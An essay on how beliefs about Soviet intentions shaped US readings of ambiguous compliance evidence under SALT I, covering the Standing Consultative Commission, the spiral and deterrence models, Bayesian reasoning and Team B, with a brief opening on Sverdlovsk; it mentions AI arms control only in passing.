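# How beliefs about a rival's intent shaped readings of ambiguous arms control evidence, from SALT to AI

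## How a government judges whether a rival is keeping an arms agreement

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rival states may build, test or deploy. Each party has to judge whether the other is complying, usually from incomplete evidence. Most of the experience with this comes from the nuclear agreements that the United States signed with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, from 1972 on. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that these agreements set up no independent organisation to collect data, rule on disputes or enforce the terms. Each government watched the other with its own instruments, drew its own conclusions and took its complaints to a joint commission. Rival states would face the same problem of judging compliance if they agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence.

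A large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, can serve two purposes that are hard to tell apart in a satellite photograph. It may give early warning of a missile attack, which the main US-Soviet treaty on missile defence allowed, or it may track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them, which the treaty severely restricted. In the 1980s, when the Soviets proposed sorting radars into types, Washington instructed its delegation to reply that comparing the physical features satellites could observe would give "only ambiguous conclusions" (Department of State, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*). Analysts who think the rival wants a shield behind which it could attack will see the beginnings of one, while those who think it fears a surprise attack will see a warning system.

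The photograph is ambiguous evidence, an observation that is reasonably likely whether or not the rival is cheating. Observers tend to conflate four questions in such a case: what the satellite saw, whether it violates the wording of the treaty, what the rival built it for, and what it implies about the rival's wider aims. A government can be certain of the radar's position to within metres and still have to guess its purpose.

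### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information on what the rival does. Verification is the political judgement of whether what the monitors found amounts to compliance, though people often use "verification" for both. In his October 1971 talk *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, CIA director Helms considered "monitoring" the more precise word. He wanted his officers to stay out of policy disputes beyond monitoring.

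His example was the SA-5, a Soviet missile that everyone agreed could shoot down aircraft. Some analysts believed it could also stop ballistic missiles, or that the Soviets could upgrade it to do so. If they were right, a treaty on missile defences would have to control the SA-5. Helms expected the policy departments to split on this "according to their hopes and fears", since the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency existed to negotiate treaties and the Pentagon to keep the country militarily secure. The CIA was to give its best judgement of the missile and leave the decision to others. Helms admitted some unease about whether this could last, because his officers were by then sitting week after week in the committees where the departments argued.

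The difference had practical consequences in 1979, when the Senate took up SALT II, a second treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined how well the United States could monitor the treaty and warned that reconnaissance could not provide absolute certainty and had sometimes underestimated the pace of Soviet deployments. *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (Mohr, 1979), in the New York Times, reported that the committee's full report avoided the word "verification" and left each of the 100 senators to decide whether the country could verify the treaty. The Carter administration, however, cited the committee's findings in a statement of 5 October as support for its own conclusion that the treaty was "adequately verifiable" (The American Presidency Project, 1979).

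Whether verification is adequate depends on how much undetected cheating a country thinks it can tolerate, which no satellite can measure. According to Podvig and Woolf, the working standard from the 1970s on was that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it. Under that standard, officials still have to decide which violations are significant.

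A government may be unsure what its rival is doing (factual ambiguity) or whether the treaty forbids it (semantic ambiguity). *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991) uses "ambiguity" only for the factual kind, which suits its mathematics. A history of these disputes has to cover both, because many early US-Soviet complaints arose from vague treaty language, as Podvig and Woolf point out.

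Helms's staff ran into semantic ambiguity before any treaty existed. Everyone in Washington agreed that the talks should cover strategic bombers, but that agreement broke down over what made a bomber strategic. The test could be size, weight or range, and range could be measured from different starting points. Helms found that each side framed its definitions to cover as much of the other's force, and as little of its own, as possible.

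Better cameras can reduce factual ambiguity, but they cannot settle what an agreement's words mean and may start new arguments about them. O'Neill observes that a government that once complained about the number of missiles may begin complaining about their details as surveillance improves. Vague wording also makes whether a state is complying a separate question from what it intends. An aggressive state can exploit a loophole without violating the text, and a state can break a clear rule because it is inconvenient, even if its aims are defensive.

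### What the 1972 agreements limited

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and are usually called SALT I.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country confident of getting its missiles through has less reason to build more. The Department of State (1972) told Nixon that limits on defence would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred both countries from deploying a defence of their whole territory or providing a base for one. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at either. A 1974 protocol reduced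 this to one site. The parties also agreed not to give other weapons, such as air-defence missiles, the ability to counter ballistic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty left undefined. The treaty had no expiry date, but ended when the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

Under Article VI, each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its own territory, facing outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. This rule could be checked by satellite, which can see a radar's position and direction but not its purpose. However, the parties also agreed not to deploy other phased-array radars whose power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres exceeded three million, unless the radars were for tracking objects in space or monitoring the treaty itself.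 A large radar deep inside the country could therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller one. It froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The United States had 1,054, and the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Neither side could convert launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones such as the Soviet SS-9, or enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent.

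The two sides had not agreed on what made a missile heavy. The State Department could report only that the United States had said it would regard as heavy any missile significantly greater in volume than the SS-11, the largest existing light type. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement also did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, so both sides were free to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile.

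The choice of limits depended a good deal on what satellites could detect. Moscow refused any kind of on-site inspection that Washington thought useful, so the agreements relied instead on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Helms said both governments knew the phrase referred to reconnaissance satellites, but the Soviets would not agree explicitly to anything that might look like an infringement of their sovereignty. He said the CIA could count silos and aircraft from orbit, but nobody had found a way to determine from 100 miles up how many warheads a missile carried. The United States would notice a forbidden mobile ICBM programme, but it might take as long as a year.

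Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or impede them through deliberate concealment. Article XII added that neither side had to change its current construction practices, so a cover over a building site might be a violation or just the builders' usual practice. To address such doubts, the treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where US and Soviet representatives privately discussed compliance questions and ambiguous situations. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), US commissioner Robert Buchheim said that each American question began with an intelligence finding that something "possibly questionable" had happened, or might have.

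### The spiral model and the deterrence model

An observer interpreting a rival's ambiguous conduct will rely on a view of why the rival arms. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two such views in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but many of the steps that make one safer make the other less safe, which scholars call the security dilemma. Each side arms out of fear, doesn't see how threatening this looks to the other, and mistakes the other's response for hostility. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a state punishes its rival expecting better behaviour, but the rival behaves worse. The state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. The usual example is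 the outbreak of the First World War in 1914.

In the deterrence model, the rival wants gains. It takes concessions as signs of weakness, demands more, and may dismiss a final warning even when the other side means it. The usual example is the British policy of conciliation in the 1930s. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, says the model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, that the two sides share few interests, that the rival knows the defender does not seek conquest, and that it treats weakness on one issue as a sign of weakness on others. But Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), concedes that neither 1914 nor the 1930s closely fits the model it is supposed to illustrate.

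The spiral and deterrence models predict opposite reactions to an accusation of cheating on an arms agreement. In the spiral model, a rival that is accused while complying will suspect that its accuser wants an excuse to build more weapons. It will build more of its own as a hedge, and the agreement may collapse even though nobody broke it, so a false accusation is the worse error. In the deterrence model, missing a violation is worse, because a rival that cheats and hears no complaint will cheat further and probably test the other side's resolve elsewhere.

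The deterrence model assumes that the Soviet Union knew the United States would never attack it. If so, the Soviet Union could not have built a new radar out of fear, which rules out the most natural innocent explanation. People in government easily make this assumption. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), Jervis found that statesmen generally think their own intentions are clear to others, especially when those intentions are not expansionist, and that they rarely try to see their own actions through an adversary's eyes.

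Still, we cannot infer whether someone expected a rival to cheat from what they thought of its aims. A frightened state may cheat as insurance, and an expansionist state may keep a treaty that suits it. Helms gave two reasons to expect the latter of Moscow: the Soviets would presumably sign only what served their interests and so would want to preserve it, and getting caught cheating would be a major political setback. Podvig and Woolf add that some of the treaties merely ratified forces that the two sides would probably have chosen anyway, in which case a violation would have gained them little. Someone who believed the Soviets were expansionist could therefore reasonably have expected them to comply with at least some of the limits.

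Glaser's main objection is that the two models leave out rivals that are both greedy and insecure. Leniency may encourage such a rival to apply pressure, while harshness makes it more afraid, so neither camp's standard advice is safe. Jervis wanted the camps to do more than trade assumptions. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study site, he urges people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would test their view, a question that can be stated exactly in probability theory.

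### How far the evidence should move an observer

An observer begins with a prior, the probability of cheating before the new evidence arrives. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the rival is cheating, divided by how probable it is if the rival is complying. Combining the two gives the posterior, the probability of cheating after the evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, where a 10% chance becomes 1 to 9 and a 60% chance becomes 3 to 2:

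posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (Zlotnick, 1972) describes research in which CIA analysts tried using the theorem. They judged only the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, and a computer updated the odds. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and seeing them move doubles the odds of war.

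Suppose a satellite photographs a building site that would turn up 60% of the time if the rival were cheating and 20% of the time if it were complying. The site is then three times as likely if the rival is cheating. Two analysts accept that figure, but one trusted the rival before seeing the photograph and the other did not.

| | Trusting analyst | Distrustful analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 60% |
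| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | 3 to 2 |
| Odds after the photograph | 1 to 3 | 9 to 2 |
| Posterior | 25% | 82% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% | 81 | 6 |

Both analysts now think cheating is more likely, and neither has made a mistake, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 50 percentage points to 57. To get from their starting estimates to 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, the distrustful analyst needs evidence with a ratio of 6 and the trusting analyst needs a ratio of 81. Two observations as strong as this photograph, counting the photograph itself, would bring the distrustful analyst to 93%. The trusting analyst would need four to reach 90%, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81.

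The observations have to be independent. Four photographs of the same building site are nearly one piece of evidence, and an analyst who multiplies by the ratio once for each photograph will end up far too confident.

O'Neill argues that analysts are not being prejudiced or stubborn when they let their prior beliefs count, because those beliefs may rest on real experience of the other side's goals and political culture. That seems right, but Bayes' rule covers only how evidence should change a belief, and an analyst can apply it perfectly to a prior that was badly wrong from the start.

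The likelihood ratio is also a problem because it requires two estimates, and officials sometimes gave only one. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US secretary of defense, explained that the intelligence agencies spoke of "high confidence" when they had a 90 to 100% chance of detecting a violation. Such ratings leave out how often a complying rival would produce the same signs. O'Neill objects to them because a monitor who declares a violation every time, however weak the evidence, will never miss one.

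That figure depends on which innocent explanations the analyst is willing to consider. Zlotnick imagines a large country that has threatened a small neighbour for some time and then moves troops to the border. The movement looks like strong evidence of invasion, but an analyst who already thinks the large country is applying pressure short of war will expect to see troops there anyway, and the ratio falls to about 1. The same thing happens with a large inland radar once somebody suggests that it tracks satellites. Such an explanation may be correct, but analysts can also use one to avoid ever changing their minds. The best protection is to ask how plausible the explanation would have seemed before the photograph arrived.

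Prior beliefs also affect how much analysts trust a report. In 1962, Cuban refugees described objects near Havana that resembled medium-range missiles. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who doubted their reports may well have done so because shipping missiles to Cuba seemed too foolish a move for Moscow. Such an analyst counts the prior twice, once in the starting odds and again, without noticing, in the likelihood ratio. This is harder to defend than the disagreement in the table, where both analysts gave the photograph the same weight.

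Two analysts who see the same probability of cheating after weighing the evidence may still disagree about whether to accuse the rival. O'Neill assigns a value to each combination of cheating or complying with accusing or keeping quiet, in a fuller model that also lets the rival anticipate the decision. A simpler version counts only the harm from false alarms and missed violations. In that version, accusing is the better choice when the odds of cheating are higher than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed violation. Suppose both analysts put the chance of cheating at 50%. One holds the deterrence model, considers a missed violation twice as bad as a false alarm, and would accuse at any probability above 33%. The other holds the spiral model, considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed violation, and would accuse only above 80%.

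A government can also reasonably raise a question privately in the SCC on much thinner evidence than it would need for a public charge, because a private question does less damage if the suspicion is wrong. Whether a government makes a public charge is a poor guide to what it believes. A government that weighed the harms as the first analyst does would publicly accuse a rival it thought more likely innocent than guilty, while one that weighed them as the second does would say nothing about a rival it thought probably guilty.

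## The SALT I disputes and their critics, 1972–1980

### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) on 21 December 1972, and it first met in Geneva in May 1973. Its mandate covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a violation. According to an official fact sheet, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the commissioners first worked out how each side should dismantle surplus weapons, which took until June 1974. The United States first raised compliance questions at the SCC in early 1975, in a special session it had requested.

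The Standing Consultative Commission could publish nothing about its private proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, defended this rule before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979. He said it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that there had been a violation. Either government could still go public without its commissioner's consent. Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, thought the Soviets would put up with almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly when Americans used it in public. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that, because of this secrecy, people heard specific accusations in the press and only general reassurance from the government, and tended to believe the accusations.

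A Defense Department paper described how Washington handled questions about SALT compliance. Intelligence analysts compared their findings with the text of the agreements. A working group from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff then judged whether there was a compliance question. Important or disputed cases went to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials, and the president decided which questions to raise. Few people saw the intelligence, and the Defense Department conceded in the paper that this secrecy had helped to spread rumours. President Ford wrote on the paper that it "may answer responsible critics", a comment Connor (1976) passed on in *SALT Compliance*.

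Buchheim told the senators that nobody had written down criteria for choosing questions, and he doubted that anyone should. A question had to concern a term of an agreement, and it should not be trivial or reveal intelligence sources. Graybeal said the United States did not raise anything lightly, even in private, and wanted to establish the facts first. In one case it waited more than a year.

### The extra silos and the SA-5 radar

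Graybeal listed eight questions that the United States had raised, and he considered four of them the most important. The State Department described all eight in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with the hearing.

The first of the four disputes concerned silos. The freeze on fixed ICBM launchers barred both countries from starting new ones after 1 July 1972. In early 1973 American intelligence found the Soviets building additional silos of a different design at several launch sites. If these were for missiles, the Soviets had broken the agreement within a year of signing it. Nixon raised this with Brezhnev in Washington that June. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch-control facilities, the protected posts from which crews would fire the missiles in other silos. Some officials in Washington had already guessed this but could not confirm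 it.

Over the next year and a half the Soviets started more silos of this type near their older launch-control facilities, where one would expect replacements to go. As more intelligence came in, the Americans concluded that the silos probably were control posts, but they still worried that the Soviets might convert them later. The Pentagon paper that Connor forwarded estimated that the Soviets would have about 150 of these silos if they repeated the pattern across their whole missile force, and the Americans had found nothing in the design that ruled out conversion. Washington kept the question open until early 1977, when it accepted that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control.

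Critics were less satisfied. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), by the congressional fellow John Behuncik, stated that the Soviets were already building 150 silos, although the Pentagon had given that figure as a projection. It also listed features that the new silos shared with missile silos, such as blow-away doors and launcher-type suspension. These features do little to show whether the silos were meant for missiles or control posts, since a control post that has to survive a nuclear attack needs much of the same protection. The foundation itself thought it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles when they knew the Americans would notice.

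The SA-5 case was harder. The question was whether the Soviets had tested this air-defence missile's radar "in an ABM mode", which the ABM Treaty prohibited but did not define. During 1973 the Americans detected a signal resembling the SA-5 radar's while the Soviets were testing ballistic missiles. In April 1974 the Americans linked the signal to missiles in flight and re-entering the atmosphere, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that it came from an SA-5 radar tracking the missiles.

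The Soviets might have been adapting the SA-5 to counter missiles, collecting data for some new defence, or using the radar as a measuring instrument on a test range. The United States had allowed for the last, innocent explanation in April 1972, when its delegation declared that it would not count radars used for range safety or instrumentation.

The Americans asked about the radar in February 1975. The Soviets answered that they had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit instrumentation. The Americans detected no more of this activity after the end of February, and in April they closed the question.

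The Pentagon's account called this the "one debatable exception" to a record without clear violations. It noted that the Soviets had other radars for range work, which weakens the innocent explanation. It also noted that they had ABM radars that could measure a missile's path at least as precisely. This weakens one of the hostile explanations, because the Soviets had little reason to collect data with a suspect radar if a permitted one would do. They may still have been testing the SA-5 itself. However, the State Department said in 1979 that an upgrade would have required many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system, and that these had not occurred.

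The Heritage Foundation found it strange that the Soviets had tested the radar more than a dozen times but never the missile. But this is what one would expect if the radar was a range instrument. The foundation also suggested that the Soviets had stopped testing because they had all the data they wanted, while the Pentagon thought the timing pointed to a circumvention of the treaty. The Soviets would have stopped if they had finished cheating, if they had just been caught cheating, or if they were complying and wanted to end the argument. Their stopping is therefore weak evidence for any of these readings.

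### The SS-19 and the late dismantling

The dispute over the SS-19 missile was about whether it counted as "heavy", not about what the Soviets were doing with it. The Interim Agreement barred heavy missiles from launchers for light ones, but the Soviets had rejected every numerical definition of "heavy". They also made clear that they disagreed with the American declaration, issued on the last day of the talks, that any missile significantly larger than the SS-11 was heavy.

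In April 1973 the Soviets began testing the SS-19, and by early 1975 they were deploying it. Its volume was about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the SS-11. They had kept to the 10 to 15 percent limit on enlarging silos, but the Heritage Foundation pointed out that a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 52 percent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the rule allowed an increase in only one dimension.

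When the United States complained in January 1975, the Soviets replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had settled the matter in 1972. The two sides took the argument to the SALT II talks, where they eventually agreed to use the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light missile. The Pentagon's authors found no violation, but they accused the Soviets of "utter disregard" for the American statement and warned that on the apparent Soviet reading a "light" missile could be almost as big as the heavy SS-9.

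Graybeal was blunter about the American side. He thought the Soviets had refused a definition because they knew exactly how big the SS-19 would be. The limit on silo dimensions kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, which had been the main worry at the time. But "no one should have dreamed" that it would also keep out the SS-19.

The last case involved a real breach. The Soviets could have more than 740 submarine missile launchers only if they retired older launchers to make room. Under procedures that the SCC completed in 1974, they had four months from the start of a new submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling the launchers it replaced. They had to do this so thoroughly that restoring an old launcher would take at least as long as building a new one.

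By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle, and the Americans could see they would not finish in time. Before Washington could raise the matter, the Soviets admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 of them and promised to do so by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they met both conditions, apart from minor discrepancies in procedure at some sites.

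Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that this was a clear violation of the SCC procedures and the only violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself. McCrory left that to the lawyers, and Graybeal said the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement. The Soviets had therefore broken a SALT obligation without, as far as anyone knew, ever exceeding a SALT limit.

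Soviet intentions are harder to infer from the delay. The Soviets blamed technical problems, which may have been true, but they may also have been testing how long the Americans would wait. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer, judged that the admission had been difficult for Moscow and must have needed approval from the top, which suggests that the government wanted to preserve the agreement. But the Soviets knew that American satellites were watching the old silos, so they had little to lose by confessing first.

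### Soviet complaints

The most serious Soviet complaint was about the shelters that the US Air Force put over its Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The first shelters, used from 1962, covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 the Air Force began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve stood over silos at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Americans said they needed the shelters to keep the weather off while concrete cured and welders worked. The Soviets said the shelters were deliberate concealment, and raised the issue through diplomats in 1973, then in the SCC in 1975.

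Graybeal called this the only real and legitimate Soviet concern. He gave no reasons at the hearing, but someone in his job would probably have worried that a shelter of that size hides a silo just when a satellite would need to check whether builders are enlarging it. The Interim Agreement prohibited only "deliberate" concealment, so the legality of the shelters depended on American motives, which the Soviets could not determine from satellite photographs. The United States made the same complaint in 1977, when the Soviets stretched a large net over a missile silo at a test range. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied, and then took the net down.

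In early 1977 the Americans cut the size of their shelters by almost half. The Soviets were still dissatisfied, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using the shelters. The State Department insisted that the United States had complied all along and had given them up only to meet a Soviet concern, and a Soviet official could have made the same argument about the SA-5 radar.

The Soviets also asked about 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966. Private owners, states and towns had taken over most of them. Graybeal thought the Soviets were not worried about these launchers and wanted to even out the number of complaints. Buchheim confirmed that they insisted on roughly equal numbers from each side. A Soviet complaint was therefore poor evidence that anyone in Moscow was alarmed.

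Buchheim was less comfortable about the old launchers than Graybeal was. Some were largely intact, and the Americans had not destroyed them as rigorously as the later procedures required. He said Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys".

The Soviets also complained about American radars. In 1975 they objected to one under construction on Shemya Island in Alaska, saying it contained components developed for missile defence. In 1978 they asked whether two new early-warning radars, in Massachusetts and California, might together with existing ones form the base for a nationwide defence. The Americans replied with technical details, many of them already public. The Soviets also protested about leaks to the American press, which had begun to report supposed violations before the SCC had discussed them.

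### The critics' reading of the record

By the late 1970s, several critics presented these episodes as a pattern. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviets had violated their treaties repeatedly and flagrantly. David Sullivan, a CIA analyst from 1971 to 1978, went further and argued that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. Middleton's *Deception Alleged in First Arms Talks* (1979) reported Sullivan's charges in the New York Times. Schlafly's *Faulty U.S. Intelligence* quoted him as calling the SALT talks a "smoke screen" for growing Soviet superiority.

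Sullivan gave three examples. The Soviets had refused to define a heavy missile because they were already producing the SS-19. They had won a higher limit on submarines by arguing that they had no forward bases, although they had already developed a submarine missile that could hit most American targets from Soviet ports. And Brezhnev had promised Nixon not to build land-based mobile ICBMs but would not put the promise in writing. Sullivan said the Soviets then secretly stockpiled about 100 mobile SS-16 missiles.

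Sullivan and Graybeal agreed on most of the facts about the SS-19. Both thought the Soviets had refused a definition to protect a missile they intended to deploy. Sullivan considered this deception, while Graybeal saw it as hard bargaining that the Americans had recognised at the time and recorded in their own statement. Graybeal's view is more convincing, at least about the negotiators, because a party that openly refuses a limit has not promised to observe it. Congress had more reason to feel misled because, according to Middleton, Henry Kissinger told members in June 1972 that the agreement contained a safeguard against replacing light missiles with anything larger than the biggest existing light one.

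Unlike the other charges, the one about the SS-16 concerned missiles that nobody had reported seeing. Sullivan cited public sources for a stockpile of them and said the Soviets had concealed all production. The State Department said it did not believe the Soviets had deployed any mobile ICBM. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), thought a secret stockpile unlikely because the missile's most recent tests had all failed and no commander would want to rely on it. But they conceded that the Soviets might be able to deploy up to 100 missiles of an existing type undetected. If so, the lack of sightings was weak evidence against Sullivan's claim.

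Seeing nothing could not be evidence for the stockpile either. If there is no stockpile, monitors will see nothing, barring mistakes. They will also see nothing if the Soviets have hidden one perfectly. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and for any less perfect concealment it is below 1, so anyone who believes in the stockpile must base that belief on something else.

Milburn and Watman's own argument for confidence also has a weak point. They reasoned that a new weapon must go through development, testing, production and deployment, and that even if monitors had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four was 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That figure is correct only if the four chances are independent, and they may not be, because a government that has found a way to hide its tests may well have found a way to hide its factories.

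The Heritage Foundation set out the critics' method most openly. It acknowledged that several of the charges did not amount to violations, but argued that the incidents mattered for what they revealed about Soviet attitudes, and that even minor deviations revealed more than "temporary Soviet compliance" did. It put the burden of proof on whichever side was concealing something, and urged policymakers to consider that the Soviets might be doing worse things where nobody was looking. Each of these positions is defensible, but together they left the Soviets almost no way to improve their reputation, because lapses counted against them and good behaviour hardly counted in their favour.

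In the autumn of 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected several intense sources of radiation in the Soviet Union, and some officials feared, wrongly, that the Soviets were trying to blind it with lasers. Government analysts concluded that the satellite had seen large fires along broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The foundation replied that the energy had been 10 to 1,000 times greater than a missile launch or a natural fire would produce, which was a serious objection if the measurements were right. But it also mentioned, as a further point of interest, that the sources were nowhere near known Soviet test facilities, which fits burning pipelines at least as well as lasers.

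A second paper, the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, argued that the Soviets had used the agreements to legitimise a build-up they had already begun. This may well be right, but it is a complaint about how high the limits were, since the Soviets could have done this without breaking any of them.

On 21 September 1979, the columnist Jack Anderson wrote in the Washington Post, citing CIA documents, that the Soviets had exceeded the limit of 740 submarine launchers in August 1975. American intelligence had put the excess at six before the Soviets reported 23. He added that the Soviets had lied in June 1976 when they said they had finished dismantling 50 old launchers, a job that took until October.

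Senator Frank Church read the column aloud at the hearing four days later. McCrory replied that Anderson had treated two separate events as one. In 1975 the Soviets had gone past 740, which the agreement allowed if they retired older launchers, and they had already started dismantling 34. The American estimate of six had been too low, and the Soviet figure of 23 was correct. On the 1976 delay, Graybeal admitted that the Soviets had violated the procedures and said that they eventually got back on schedule. In the declassified transcript, neither man directly answers the column's most damaging charge, that they lied about June.

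Graybeal replied more broadly that the Soviets had tested American will but had not violated either of the 1972 agreements. He thought Laird had stretched the facts. He did not think the Soviets would sign an agreement they planned to cheat on, though he expected them to press it to its limits. He said that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention that meant little to them, and that unilateral statements did not bind them.

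Graybeal was defending a commission he had helped to run, and the Carter administration was then trying to get SALT II through the Senate. But he had also spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missile and space activities. The Pentagon had also reached much the same conclusion in January 1976, under a different president and well before there was a SALT II treaty.

### Team B and the darker view of Soviet aims

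Each year the intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces. In 1976 a presidential advisory board wanted a second opinion, so the director of central intelligence, as an experiment, gave a group of outsiders access to the same data. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B, and Nitze was among its advisers.

The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly describes how its members were chosen. The organisers deliberately picked people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, in effect giving the same evidence to people with different prior beliefs. They asked the team whether it could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates supposed, and the team had at most twelve weeks to answer.

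Team B concluded that the Soviets were committed to global hegemony, sought superiority in every branch of the military, and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983. It accused the official estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. It also said the estimators had relied too heavily on what could be counted with satellites and other sensors, and had neglected Soviet doctrine and political writing.

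This criticism has considerable merit. The official estimators could not have learned Soviet aims from satellites. If they inferred those aims by imagining what they would do in the Soviets' place, they were relying on a prior belief without admitting it. Their earlier underestimates of Soviet deployments also erred in the direction the team complained of.

But Team B protected its own prior belief in a similar way. It did not accept Soviet caution as a sign of limited aims because, it said, Soviet doctrine called for caution when the balance of forces was unfavourable and bold action once it improved. On this view, a cautious Soviet Union was as dangerous as an aggressive one. The team also rejected the idea that Soviet programmes were mainly a reaction to American ones, although it had looked at American forces only to put certain Soviet programmes in perspective. Such a limited comparison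 was a poor basis for ruling out the spiral model, in which each side reacts to what it sees the other doing.

The team's chapter on submarines has the same problem. The team knew that the Soviets had invested heavily in ways of finding submarines without using sound, but it had no evidence that they had deployed such a system. It found this absence hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Heavy research spending is a fair reason to suspect that a system exists, but failing to find the system is not, for the same reason that failing to find Sullivan's stockpile could not support the claim that it existed.

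Some of the team's forecasts were wrong. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. The team's supporters could reasonably cite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as evidence of the growing boldness it had predicted. But from 1980 to 1983 the Soviets did not try to exploit a nuclear advantage over the United States.

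Opinion on the exercise remains divided. A draft intelligence memo, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), set out to determine whether the report should be revered, discarded or treated as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and finds that mirror-imaging persists in American assessments. One can accept that diagnosis and still think the team's estimates were wrong. The experiment was also incomplete, because the CIA did not give the same files to another team chosen for its milder view of Soviet aims. Comparing the two teams' conclusions could have shown how much of each came from the files and how much from the people reading them.

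## Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, 1979–1994

Satellites could count missile silos, but they were much less useful for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed not to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer germ and toxin weapons. The convention allows countries to keep disease agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a military laboratory that stores anthrax may be legal, and it provides no inspectors. Around 1980 the United States began to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the convention in two ways. One charge concerned an epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the other a poison called yellow rain, which the Soviets had supposedly supplied to their allies in Southeast Asia. The Sverdlovsk charge proved substantially right, but the yellow rain charge lost most of its evidence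 within a few years.

### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it by handling infected animal products, and more rarely by eating them or breathing in the spores. An army using anthrax as a weapon would release a cloud of spores for people to breathe in.

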